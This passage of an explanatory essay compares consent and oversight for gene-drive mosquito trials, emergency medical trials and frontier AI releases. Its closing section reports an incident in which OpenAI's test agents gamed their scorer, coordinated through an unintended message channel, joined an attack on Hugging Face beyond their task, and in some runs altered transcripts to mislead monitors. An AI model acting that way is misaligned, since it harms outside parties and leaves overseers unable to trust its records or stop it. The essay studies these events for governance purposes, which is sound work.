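Campaigners accused the project of treating villagers as guinea pigs, and the African Centre for Biodiversity put "the right to say no" in the title of its 2019 protest. On Target Malaria's side, the workshop participants thought FPIC was a poor fit because the project did not work in areas with recognised Indigenous peoples and needed a concept that covered everyone with a stake. Pare Toe and colleagues add that the critics overlooked, or perhaps distrusted, the ethics committee and the biosafety agency's public consultation.

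The argument about Indigenous peoples is unconvincing, since the 2018 decision also covers local communities and Bana is plainly one. The point about oversight is fairer, but Pare Toe and colleagues concede that neither the ethics committee nor the biosafety agency publicly reports its findings before a study starts, which makes it hard for outsiders to trust them. The critics' position is also difficult, because they were defending the right to refuse on behalf of a village that, on the available evidence, had agreed.

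### Who could refuse an AI release

Most of the people at risk from a model like GPT-6 Astra have no consent form to sign and no vote. The boldest proposal for giving the public a say came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably.

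At present a company may build what it likes unless somebody has the power to stop it. Under the statement's proposed ban, it would have to wait until the public agreed. But the statement doesn't specify how much support is required, which public has to agree, or who would lift the ban. If American voters approved superintelligence by 58 per cent to 42, people in Kenya would be in the position of Key Haven, except that the developer could not spare them by moving the project. Any legislature that adopted the idea would have to set out a voting system, which a few lines written to attract signatures can't be expected to do.

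A related proposal is to put AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals, under democratic control. The argument is that someone has to choose those goals, people disagree about them for good reasons, and a company's staff have no mandate to choose for everyone else. Voters also can't remove the head of an AI company who chooses badly, as they can a government.

There are serious arguments against democratic control of AI. A majority may want a model to treat an unpopular religion unfairly. A government that controls what chatbots say can use them for propaganda. And a vote cannot settle questions of fact, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. Supporters of democratic control can reply that constitutions already protect minorities from majorities, and that voters can decide how much risk to accept while experts measure it. The danger of propaganda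 is harder to answer. That is a reason to give public authorities power over a model's dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into hospital networks, but not over its opinions.

Elected legislatures are the obvious existing channel. They can hold public hearings, pay for expert advice and compel a company to obey, and voters can replace their members. They couldn't have debated Astra in the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning and the release, but they don't need to vote on every model. A parliament can decide in advance that a model with a certain danger rating can't be generally released until a named authority approves it. The European Union's AI Act goes some way towards this by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

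US officials have reportedly blocked several unreleased models in private. A law could make public who decides, on what grounds, and how a developer can appeal, while keeping dangerous technical details secret.

Residents near data centres can act more directly. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre, but the developer carried on with plans to build outside the city. In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted on whether large tax-funded development schemes should need voter approval in future. The city had already approved a campus intended for OpenAI and its partner Oracle, and the measure gave voters no say over the models the campus would run.

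If enough towns refused data centres, computing could become more expensive and the whole industry could slow down. But a town can't stop one dangerous model by refusing, since the company can train it somewhere else. The people of Key Haven escaped the mosquitoes when Florida's mosquito board moved its trial, whereas a town that turns away a data centre remains just as exposed to a cyberattack by the model that would have run there.

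### When a few people can block a benefit for many

The main objection to any veto is that it lets a few people deny a benefit to many others. If a gene drive could eventually prevent a tenth of the 610,000 deaths that malaria caused in 2024, each year of delay would mean 61,000 more deaths, mostly in places that had no vote on the delay. Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as more communities get a veto. If each village has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree falls below one half at 14 villages. For the 785 villages within 50 kilometres of a release in the earlier example, it is about 3 in a billion billion.

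Defenders of a local veto can reply that a refusal usually moves a project instead of ending it. Key Haven's refusal, for example, did not prevent the release of the mosquitoes elsewhere in Florida. This reply works for insects that stay close to the release point, if the researchers have another site, but not for a gene drive that would spread to the village that refused it.

Giving people a veto can also improve a project before they use that power. People on Tri Nguyen worried that *Wolbachia* might pass to humans or other animals, and many wanted assurances that Australia would try the method first. The researchers tested whether the bacterium could reach people through mosquito bites, or spread to animals such as fish and geckos that might eat the mosquitoes, and reported the results to the islanders. The first releases took place in Australia. Between January and July 2010, support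 for a pilot release at the island's meetings rose from 80.2 to 99.4 per cent, provided the health ministry approved it and the Australian results were good. McNaughton and Duong recruited most participants through open invitations, so part of the rise may reflect who chose to come. Still, the rise suggests that some objections are requests for better evidence, and a team that needs people's agreement has a strong reason to provide it.

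Neither reply would justify giving every person or town a veto over an AI model, because somebody would always refuse and any release would affect them too. It would be more practical to give an independent body the power to delay. The body could hold back the general release of a model rated "Critical" for, say, 90 days, while vetted defenders used it to repair software. If the body still objected after that, a minister or legislature would have to decide in public and give reasons. A few objectors could then slow a release but not block it permanently, and the developer could not simply ignore them.

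The delay would cost the developer money and might help a rival. It would harm the public much less, because defenders would have the model from the start. The delay would have to be longer for an open-weight model, because the company could not recall it if the objectors turned out to be right.

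## Joining local agreement to national and international authority

A national government can end a mosquito release even after a village has agreed to it and the country's regulators have approved it. Burkina Faso's government did this in August 2025, 11 days after a release that had all the required permits.

### From first permit to police raid

The consortium Target Malaria formed in 2012, and its partner in Burkina Faso was the Health Sciences Research Institute (IRSS), a public institute in Bobo-Dioulasso. The researchers planned to release sterile male mosquitoes first, then fertile males that father mostly sons, and finally males carrying a gene drive. In August 2018, the National Biosafety Agency permitted the release of up to 10,000 sterile males, according to *The Release of Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (2019). The team released several thousand at Bana in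 July 2019. T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) reports that the released males died sooner than unmodified ones.

In 2022, the team imported the second strain for laboratory work. Its males carry a gene for an enzyme that cuts up the X chromosome as sperm form, so most working sperm carry a Y chromosome. In the laboratory, about 95 per cent of the offspring were male. These males can reproduce, so some of their descendants inherit the modification. But they carry no gene drive, and IRSS predicted in *Release of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2025) that the modification would neither persist nor spread beyond the release area.

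The project's last weeks went as follows, according to Target Malaria and press reports.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The biosafety agency authorises the release |
| 15 July | The environmental agency gives a favourable opinion; the national health ethics committee also approves |
| 11 August | Researchers release the mosquitoes at the village of Souroukoudingan; a national coalition demands that the government suspend the permit |
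| 18 August | Police search IRSS, officials seal its mosquito facilities, and the authorities order the team to suspend its work |
| 22 August | The research ministry announces the end of all Target Malaria activities in the country |

The villages where the project worked had also agreed to it, and IRSS obtained individual consent from people who took part in the research. Local officials, customary and religious leaders, and representatives of nearby villages attended the release.

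Kupferschmidt's 2025 report in Science, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, puts the number of mosquitoes at about 16,000. West Africa Weekly's *Burkina Faso Bans Gates-Backed GM Mosquito Experiments, Samples To Be Destroyed Nationwide* gives 75,000, but that figure is less likely to be right because the article also calls the insects sterile, which was true only of the 2019 strain.

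A week later, police searched the institute's staff and their cars for mosquitoes. Researchers killed the insects left in the laboratory, and a government team sprayed Souroukoudingan with insecticide to kill the ones outdoors.

The biosafety agency works under the technical supervision of the research ministry, which ended the project 42 days after the agency authorised the release. The permit and the order to stop therefore came from the same part of the government. The agency may have assessed the mosquitoes carefully, but it evidently couldn't protect its decision from the ministry.

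### Why the government stopped the project

*Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub* (Adegoke, 2025) reports that the government's statement gave no clear reason. According to a database abstract of Kupferschmidt's article, the government cited a lack of public support, but the abstract also wrongly dates the release to 2023, so it is unreliable on this disputed point. Observers have instead pointed to disinformation, national sovereignty, the objections of local campaigners and the aims of the military government.

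There is good evidence that false claims about the project were circulating. The Spokesman-Review reported that pro-Russian influencers had blamed the project's mosquitoes for a deadly dengue outbreak, although different mosquitoes transmit dengue. Others claimed that the project was using mosquitoes to spread disease or sterilise people. T-Invariant concludes that Russia doomed the project.

There is much less evidence that these claims changed the government's mind. Joseph Siegle, one of T-Invariant's main experts, works at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, which the US Department of Defense funds. He considers Russian involvement a reasonable assumption but admits that nobody outside the regime knows exactly how it makes decisions. A French agency that tracks foreign interference found that the main channels of the Russian news outlet most often accused had limited reach. AFP's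 *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) also reports disinformation against the project on social media sites linked to the government. If that is right, some officials may have helped spread the claims rather than been deceived by them.

Barry and Barnhill (2025), in *Governing Emerging Technologies*, see the halt as a matter of sovereignty and legitimacy as well as science. Imperial College London leads the consortium, and most of its $173 million has come from the Gates Foundation. People had reasons to distrust this arrangement apart from Russian propaganda. Colonial governments had run medical campaigns in the region that sometimes failed, and their research did not always meet ethical standards. Burkina Faso had also tried genetically modified cotton, then returned to conventional seed after some farmers blamed the modified cotton for lower quality and higher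 costs.

The campaigners belonged to the Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnology Activities (CVAB), whose members include small farmers' and organic growers' groups. On the day of the release, they asked the government to suspend the permit and publish the documents behind it. One campaigner, Ali Tapsoba, told APA News (2025) that the mosquito eggs came from London and Italy, and the coalition warned that gene drives could have unknown and irreversible effects. That warning did not apply to the August mosquitoes, which carried no drive. But the release was a step towards releasing mosquitoes that do, and people who oppose a gene drive release can reasonably object to the steps leading to it. Their request for documents was even more reasonable, and the agencies could have published them with little trouble.

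Some scientists in Burkina Faso thought Target Malaria had communicated poorly. The project printed brochures and produced radio plays in local languages, but it never found common ground with its organised critics. Its work in the villages, however thorough, did not make up for that lack of agreement.

CVAB (2025) welcomed the halt as a victory for the country's scientific and health sovereignty. The African Centre for Biodiversity, which republished the statement, added a much more serious allegation, that the project had used intimidation and fear to obtain consent, but did not describe any incident. The audit at Bana was not independent enough to rule this out, and shutting the project down did not establish whether the allegation was true, so an outside investigation would have been useful.

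The halt also fits the government's wider policy towards foreign-backed organisations. Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in a coup in September 2022, and in June and July 2025 his government revoked the licences of 21 international or foreign-funded organisations. Yet hostility to foreigners doesn't explain why the same government issued the permits that July. The research minister had visited IRSS in March 2024 and expressed support. *AUDA-NEPAD hosts a strategic workshop in Ouagadougou on innovative technologies against malaria* describes a meeting four weeks before the release at which the health minister's chief of staff praised Target Malaria. Guissou, who wrote it, works for the project and had reason to stress the praise, but the permits are a matter of record.

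The explanation is probably a combination of factors. Science and health officials supported the project, while the leadership was already expelling foreign organisations, and the release gave opponents a visible target. This is a guess, because all four factors were present at once and a single case can't separate their effects.

The case shows that local agreement and official permits are not enough to protect a project, since this one had both. The work in the villages was still useful, because in 2019 it helped the project answer outside groups that doubted Bana's agreement.

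The government's order is also poor evidence of what the public thought. CVAB praised the government for respecting "citizens' choices", but the people of Souroukoudingan had, by the project's account, chosen to host the release. Many people elsewhere in the country may have disliked the project or never heard of it. The government had suspended several foreign broadcasters and closed organisations it disliked, so public praise or silence would have been weak evidence of people's views.

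Reported malaria cases in Burkina Faso fell by 32 per cent between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million, and reported deaths fell by 44 per cent, to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). This gives some support to campaigners who wanted the country to concentrate on proven methods. The decline is not evidence for or against the halt, because nobody had expected the August release to reduce malaria.

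### Who claims authority over gene drives in Africa

The shutdown affected researchers in other countries. In *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025), Jonathan Kayondo, who leads Target Malaria's work in Uganda, called the decision surprising because the team in Burkina Faso had obtained every approval. The Ugandan researchers lost the chance to build on that team's data and faced higher costs. In 2026 they were still working with regulators and communities but had no release planned.

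National governments have the strongest claim to decide, because they can issue permits and send the police. Two international bodies, the African Union's development agency (AUDA-NEPAD) and WHO, are trying to give them common rules. An African Union panel identified gene drive mosquitoes as a promising option in 2018, and Unitaid notes that African ministers and the Union's Executive Council later endorsed the recommendation. In May 2026, AUDA-NEPAD and WHO brought about 50 experts from 15 countries to Accra to work on a plan for governing genetic methods of pest control, according to WHO Africa's *African countries chart path for safe use of emerging genetic technologies*.

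Cooperation of this kind would help a small regulator that can't afford its own gene drive specialists, and would give neighbours a place to raise concerns before a release. All six countries that border Burkina Faso sent representatives to the July 2025 meeting that Guissou describes, where cross-border effects were on the agenda. But the Accra plan is meant to strengthen national regulators and encourage them to work together, not to give one country a veto over a release in another.

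Tanzania is developing a gene drive largely through its own institutions. The Ifakara Health Institute works with the National Institute for Medical Research, and the Vice President's Office oversees the work. The researchers want to make mosquitoes unable to transmit malaria rather than eliminate them. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that the work was still in the laboratory in June 2026, when one of its leaders said a release might be possible in five to seven years. The researchers have identified Ukerewe Island in Lake Victoria as a suitable pilot site.

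This route partly answers the complaint about imported eggs, since Tanzanian scientists made their mosquitoes in Tanzania, though with help from Imperial College London. An opinion article from Tanzania, Zawya's *Tools to end malaria are within reach if Africa leads*, defines sovereignty as owning the science, the decisions and the accountability for them. It also includes a promise that nobody will deploy the technology without the trust and consent of affected communities. The promise is ambitious for a drive that could spread to the mainland, and the article does not explain whose refusal would count. A national project may also be harder to oppose than a foreign one, because the government that regulates it wants it to succeed.

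Djibouti is taking a quicker route with a more limited aim. In October 2026, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced a three-year study there to test modified mosquitoes against an invasive species (LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*). The results are meant to guide larger studies. Djibouti will learn sooner than Tanzania whether modified insects can reduce malaria in practice. But as in Burkina Faso, a foreign university is a prominent partner, and the government could change its mind just as quickly.

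In Think Global Health, Fredros Okumu proposes that national authorities approve each trial and independent, African-led research groups run it. Developers would supply mosquitoes and safety data but would not control the trial, own its evidence or judge whether the technology was ready. Okumu would take these powers from developers even though he supports field testing and has worked at the Ifakara institute. His proposal would have removed one reason to distrust Target Malaria, which filled several of these roles at once. It would not have stopped a minister from closing the trial, and Okumu does not suggest that it should.

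### AI decisions made in another country

Burkina Faso could end the mosquito project because the laboratory, the researchers and the insects were all on its territory. Kenya has no such power over GPT-6 Astra. It could order internet providers to block ChatGPT, but an attacker in a third country could still use the model against a hospital in Nairobi. Blocking it might leave the hospital worse off, because its staff would lose a tool for finding security flaws in its systems.

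The governments with the most power over a frontier model are those of the countries where its developer and computers are based. For Astra that is mainly the United States, whose voters will bear only part of the harm if their government makes the wrong decision. A large market such as the European Union can also put pressure on a developer by threatening to shut it out. Smaller countries have little leverage, and even large ones cannot make a company switch off an open-weight model, because no company controls all the copies.

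A developer might try to close this gap by consulting people abroad. It could pay for panels in 50 countries, publish every objection and change its plans in response. This would be well worth doing, but it wouldn't mean that any of those countries had consented. A panel of Kenyan hospital managers can't give permission on behalf of Kenya, and a later government could ban the service whatever the panel had said. The developer should describe the panel's views as advice and not as the country's consent.

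International agreement on AI is far less developed than on modified organisms. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of modified organisms, has 173 states and the European Union as parties, and guidance under it covers gene drives. For frontier AI, the most important talks in autumn 2026 were between two governments.

After a summit between the United States and China that September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must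 always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, and that alone might justify the talks. But the leaders announced no limit on what either country's companies may build or release, and no common test of danger. Unpublished commitments are also hard for anyone else to check. The other countries that would suffer from a serious failure took no part in the talks, so even a detailed agreement would have lacked their consent.

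The two countries have many of the strongest developers, so rules that bound both would protect many people elsewhere. Two governments can also agree faster than 190. These are strong reasons to start with these two, but other countries would still have had no say in the rules that protect them.

### Dividing a decision between three levels

Under layered approval, local, national and international bodies each decide part of the question. This works best if each body decides only what it is in a position to judge. Villagers know whether they want researchers on their land but not how far a drive will spread, which a national regulator can assess. However, the regulator has no authority to accept that spread on behalf of a neighbouring country.

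| Level | Its part in a gene drive release | Its part in an AI release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Whether to host the release, and on what terms | Whether a hospital or workplace uses the model, or a town hosts a data centre | Cannot control effects that arrive from elsewhere |
| National | Whether the release is safe enough to permit | Whether a model with a certain danger rating may go on general sale | Speaks only for its own people and may reverse itself |
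| International | Warning countries the insects could reach, and hearing their objections | Setting common tests, warning other governments and hearing their objections | Usually has little power to enforce anything |

For AI, local agreement is weaker than national or international authority, because refusing to use a model does not protect a community from attackers who use it. National and international bodies must therefore make more of the decision than they would in a mosquito trial.

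Suppose three bodies at different levels must all approve a project, and each approves a sound project 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. If their judgements are independent, a sound project has a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of passing, and a dangerous one has a 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, chance. Requiring all three approvals therefore blocks almost all dangerous projects, but also more than a quarter of sound ones.

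The protection depends heavily on the three bodies making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same misleading test results from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistake. In the worst case, a dangerous project still passes 20 per cent of the time, as it would with only one body. Paying for a second set of tests would then be more useful than adding another committee.

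**Delay.** Three six-month reviews take 18 months one after another but six if they run at the same time. Target Malaria took almost three years to go from importing each of its strains to releasing it, and after 13 years in Burkina Faso it had not released a gene drive. Much of that time went to laboratory work and training, so regulators were not responsible for all of it. Still, people die because of delay, and Lanzaro and Kormos blame much of the delay on the search for a global framework.

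Their complaint is a good reason to involve each level of authority only when its people are at risk. Releasing males that soon disappear requires a village's agreement and a national permit. Neighbouring countries should join the decision once researchers propose a drive that could cross the border. An AI developer would likewise have to warn foreign governments only before a serious step, such as the general release of a model rated "Critical". The reviewing bodies should work to deadlines, because an AI model can be out of date before a slow review ends.

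**Capture** happens when a body that should judge an industry comes to serve it. Moloo (2018) objected that Target Malaria employees had joined the official teams of at least two African countries in treaty negotiations on gene drives. AUDA-NEPAD is helping to design Africa's rules and has also promoted the technology. Its *Gene Drive Governance in Africa* lists training for African treaty negotiators among the agency's achievements. A delegate could therefore learn about gene drives from an agency that favours them and then negotiate alongside a developer's employee.

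An innocent explanation is that few people understand gene drives well and many of those experts work on them, so a negotiating team without developers might know too little. The same is true of frontier AI, where the companies employ a large share of the experts. It would probably be best to let developers give evidence but not vote or draft the rules, and to make delegates declare who pays them. Testers also need money that the developer can't withdraw. A levy on all large developers, paid into a public fund, would be better than fees from the company whose model is being tested.

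Governments can also capture a review. Burkina Faso's biosafety agency answered to a ministry that could overrule it within weeks, and another ministry might just as easily pressure an agency to approve a project the ministry favors. A regulator with its own budget and a duty to publish its reasons would be harder to pressure into either approving or rejecting a project. Elected ministers should be able to overrule it but should have to explain why in public.

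Giving every country a veto over AI releases would be as unworkable as giving one to every village near a gene drive. Even if each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 per cent chance of approving a model, all of them would approve only about one time in seven. A duty to warn other countries and answer their objections is more realistic. Before the general release of a model rated "Critical", the developer's home government would tell other governments the rating, the planned date and how their hospitals and banks should prepare. Those governments could object in writing, and the home government would have to reply before the release went ahead.

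The home government could still give a poor reply and allow the release. Rivals such as the United States and China would also hesitate to reveal what their best models can do, because detailed test results might help the other side build or use similar models. But a rating, a date and a list of precautions would reveal little, and governments could share them through the incident channel announced in September.

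## Monitoring, stopping and answering for harm

A board, village or government that approves a risky project relies on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, people are living with something they never agreed to. Whoever gives permission should therefore decide at the start which results would end the project, who will look for them and who must act. These decisions are much harder to make later, when the sponsor has spent its money, the researchers have years of work at stake, and somebody can usually find an innocent explanation for each bad result.

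Emergency trials need such conditions more than most research does, because an unconscious patient can't read about bad results and leave.

### How a data monitoring committee works

The EFIC rule requires every trial to have an independent data monitoring committee. Under FDA guidance, the committee should include doctors who know the condition and at least one statistician, and some committees add an ethicist. Members should have no serious financial interest in the result and should not enroll patients in the trial.

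In many trials, neither the doctors nor the sponsor knows how the two groups are faring. A doctor who thought one treatment was working better might stop enrolling patients or treat them differently. But at agreed points, a statistician gives the committee a comparison of deaths and serious complications in each group. The committee can then recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

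A committee that stopped whenever one group looked worse would abandon many good treatments. Statisticians therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the treatment made no difference. Testing once at the usual level of 0.05 gives a false alarm one time in 20. Testing at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first result below 0.05, raises that to about 14 per cent. Stopping rules correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in early tests. Under the common Haybittle–Peto rule, a committee recommends stopping early only if the p-value is below 0.001. Many committees will stop on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because more patients could be harmed while they wait to be certain.

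The committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the decision. But the FDA can halt a trial and a review board can withdraw its approval, so one of them would probably stop a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths.

### Two blood substitutes

Diaspirin cross-linked haemoglobin (DCLHb) is a chemically stabilised form of the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Its maker, Baxter, hoped it would keep oxygen flowing to the organs of badly injured people and planned to test it in 850 patients at American trauma centres. Doctors added either DCLHb or salt solution to the usual treatment, which included donated blood. The trial was among the first to use the EFIC rule.

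Baxter stopped its DCLHb trial after 112 patients, when an early review of the data showed more deaths among patients given DCLHb. Sloan, Koenigsberg and colleagues published the results in JAMA in 1999. PolyHeme, a similar product from Northfield Laboratories, went through a full trial, which Moore and colleagues reported in the Journal of the American College of Surgeons in 2009.

| | DCLHb | PolyHeme |
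|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 112, of whom 98 received an infusion | 714 |
| Deaths with the product | 24 of 52 (46%) within 28 days | 13.4% within 30 days |
| Deaths in the comparison group | 8 of 46 (17%) | 9.6% |
| What happened | Baxter stopped the trial early | The trial finished, and the FDA refused to approve the product |

The p-value for the DCLHb deaths was 0.003. A benefit with that p-value would not have been enough to stop the trial under the Haybittle–Peto rule, but understandably nobody wanted to wait for more deaths. If enrolment had continued to 850 and the death rates had stayed the same, another 373 people would have received DCLHb, and about 107 more of them would have died than if they had been given salt solution. The true figure would probably have been lower, since trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the difference between treatments. Still, the committee's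 review of the data may well have saved dozens of people who had no chance to refuse.

The PolyHeme trial was a harder case. Its monitoring committee reviewed the data after 60, 120, 250 and 500 patients, and recommended continuing each time. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final difference in death rates runs from about 1 percentage point lower with PolyHeme to 8.5 points higher. The trial therefore didn't show that PolyHeme killed people, but it also fell far short of showing that it was safe. Northfield filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

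### When the ambulance reaches the hospital

Critics of the PolyHeme trial objected mainly to its design, which delayed giving blood to some patients after they reached hospital. Ambulance crews, who carried no blood, gave patients either PolyHeme or salt solution. In hospital, patients in the salt solution group could receive donated blood. Those in the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours, or until they had received six units, before doctors gave them blood.

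In 2006, the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected to this in an open letter to review boards. EFIC requires that existing treatment be unsatisfactory. That was true in the ambulance, but the hospital had blood, which doctors knew worked.

Northfield replied that blood was not satisfactory either, because many badly injured patients died despite receiving it, and early transfusions were associated with organ failure. The design also had a scientific rationale, because the typical journey to hospital took 26 minutes, far too short to show whether PolyHeme could keep someone alive for hours on a battlefield or in a remote area.

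The objection seems stronger to me than the reply, though the question was a reasonable one to study. The patient in a city hospital bore the risk of a trial whose answer might help a soldier far from a blood bank, but EFIC requires a prospect of direct benefit for that patient. Only Northfield's point about organ failure addressed this. Organ failure turned out to be slightly more common with PolyHeme, at 7.4 per cent against 5.5 per cent, although nobody could have known that in advance.

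Public consultation and the monitoring committee were both unlikely to solve this problem. Feldman and colleagues' list, drawn from the FDA's files, shows 2,993 survey responses for PolyHeme and none for DCLHb, but a respondent who approves of a trial hasn't checked whether it meets the rule. A monitoring committee counts deaths in a trial whose design others have already approved, so a trial with an unfair design can run as planned even while the committee monitors it.

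### Testing mosquitoes in stages

Unlike stopping a drug trial, which protects the next patient, stopping a mosquito release protects the next village only if the mosquitoes already released die out.

The US National Academies therefore recommended working in phases, which Collins lists as preparation, laboratory research, field research, staged release into the environment, and surveillance afterwards. Researchers use two safeguards along the way, containment and confinement. Containment means physical barriers, such as cages, or geographic isolation. Confinement means ecological or biological limits, such as a climate the organism can't survive, that keep it from persisting where it isn't wanted. Researchers give up the cages when they begin releases, and a self-sustaining drive also lacks the biological limit that makes sterile insects disappear.

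Target Malaria planned its strains in roughly this order.

| Stage | What researchers can learn | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and cages | Whether the modification works, and whether resistance appears | They kill the insects |
| Sterile males | How long released males live, how far they fly and whether they join mating swarms | The insects die without offspring |
| Fertile males that father mostly sons | How a modification passes through wild generations, and how soon it fades | It should fade, but over many generations |
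| Self-sustaining gene drive | Whether it spreads and reduces malaria, and what else changes | It may keep spreading |

The sterile-male release at Bana in 2019 shows what an early stage can teach. Yao reports in *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* that the team released about 14,850 marked males, of which 6,428 were modified and the rest were unmodified siblings for comparison. Over 20 days it recaptured 527, mostly by sweeping nets through mating swarms. The modified males died sooner and travelled less than their siblings. The team also estimated that the village had 28,000 to 37,000 wild males, which it would need to know to plan any later release. It then collected mosquitoes every month for seven months and found no modified ones.

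Finding no modified mosquitoes is reassuring after a release of sterile males, but it would mean much less after a release of males carrying a gene drive. If researchers catch n mosquitoes and none carries a modification, the true share of carriers could still be as high as about 3/n. With a catch of 1,000, that is 0.3 per cent, or 90 males in a population of 30,000. If those males were sterile they would soon die, but if they had a working drive they could start spreading it again.

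The third stage is meant to narrow this gap, because the modification passes to offspring without a drive to spread it. Suppose 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry the modification and its share falls by 30 per cent each generation. After ten generations, about 0.03 per cent would carry it. The drive in the earlier example rose from 1 per cent to 94 per cent in the same time. The shutdown in Burkina Faso prevented researchers from observing the modification's decline in the field.

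Even perfect results from the first three stages can't fully predict what a drive will do, because none of the insects used in those stages carries a modification that spreads by itself. Scientists have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first. This would leave another modification in the wild population and might not reach every carrier of the first. It also could not restore a species that had declined because the mosquitoes disappeared.

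A better idea is to build the limit into the insect, as in the localized drives that Esvelt favours. Collins describes several designs. In a daisy-chain drive, each genetic element helps the next one to spread, but nothing helps the first, so the chain eventually runs out. Others spread only when modified insects exceed a certain share of the population. If that threshold is one half, and an isolated population contains 30,000 modified mosquitoes, researchers could in principle reverse the change by releasing more than 30,000 unmodified ones. They would have to breed a great many mosquitoes, though, and neighbouring populations might interfere.

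### Hosted models and published weights

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can also release it in stages, starting with a few testers and then adding customers. It can tighten the safeguards and, if necessary, switch the model off. It loses that control once it publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters).

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

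Moonshot deserves some credit for this precaution. People who download a model can run it without the hosted service's filter, but a skill the model never learned is missing from every copy. In that respect, the precaution resembles a biological limit on a mosquito. However, the model kept most of the skill, and anyone with the weights, some expertise and enough computing power can try to train the rest back in.

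There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records abroad. Independent researchers can examine it, and no foreign company or government can cut off access. The comparison with a gene drive also has limits. A drive becomes harder to stop with every generation, but a file doesn't reproduce on its own, and old copies of a model may become less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can exploit.

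That last point is an argument for waiting. Twelve days of hosted access is very little time to find out how people misuse a model, and too little for a small clinic to fix anything. A developer could instead publish the weights after several months, on conditions announced beforehand, such as that outside testers had found no serious new danger and vendors had fixed most of the flaws the model had discovered. Waiting would achieve less if a rival published sooner, but it would still avoid adding another permanent risk before anyone had measured it.

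### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested OpenAI's ability to stop AI agents, because the attacking agents ran on computers it controlled. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed independent account.

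On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments in which tens of thousands of agents had to break into test software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or about ten a minute.

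Many of the agents aimed to fool the program that scored their work. By 11 July, about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI. So OpenAI didn't know it needed to switch off its agents, and Hugging Face, which knew about the attack, could only defend its own systems because only OpenAI had the power to switch off every agent.

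A committee that meets every few months would be too slow to stop the agents, which went from their first message to a coordinated attack in under three days. An emergency trial can wait for its next 100 patients, but an AI developer needs automatic limits. For example, if an agent contacts a computer outside an approved list, the system could cut its network connection and pause every related run until a person has investigated. False alarms would interrupt legitimate work, but that is tolerable for agents whose assigned task is hacking.

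The limits must also rely on records that the agents can't change. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the runs it evaluated, agents had altered what their transcripts showed to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases it saw were small, but a monitor that reads only the transcript could miss the behaviour it is meant to catch.

METR's team arrived on 29 July, when it could explain the attack but no longer stop it. OpenAI decided which dates the team could examine and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack were outside the scope, so the report does not explain why nobody at OpenAI intervened sooner, which is the most important question here. To its credit, OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps, extending a planned two-day visit to six days, and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts.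 METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits.

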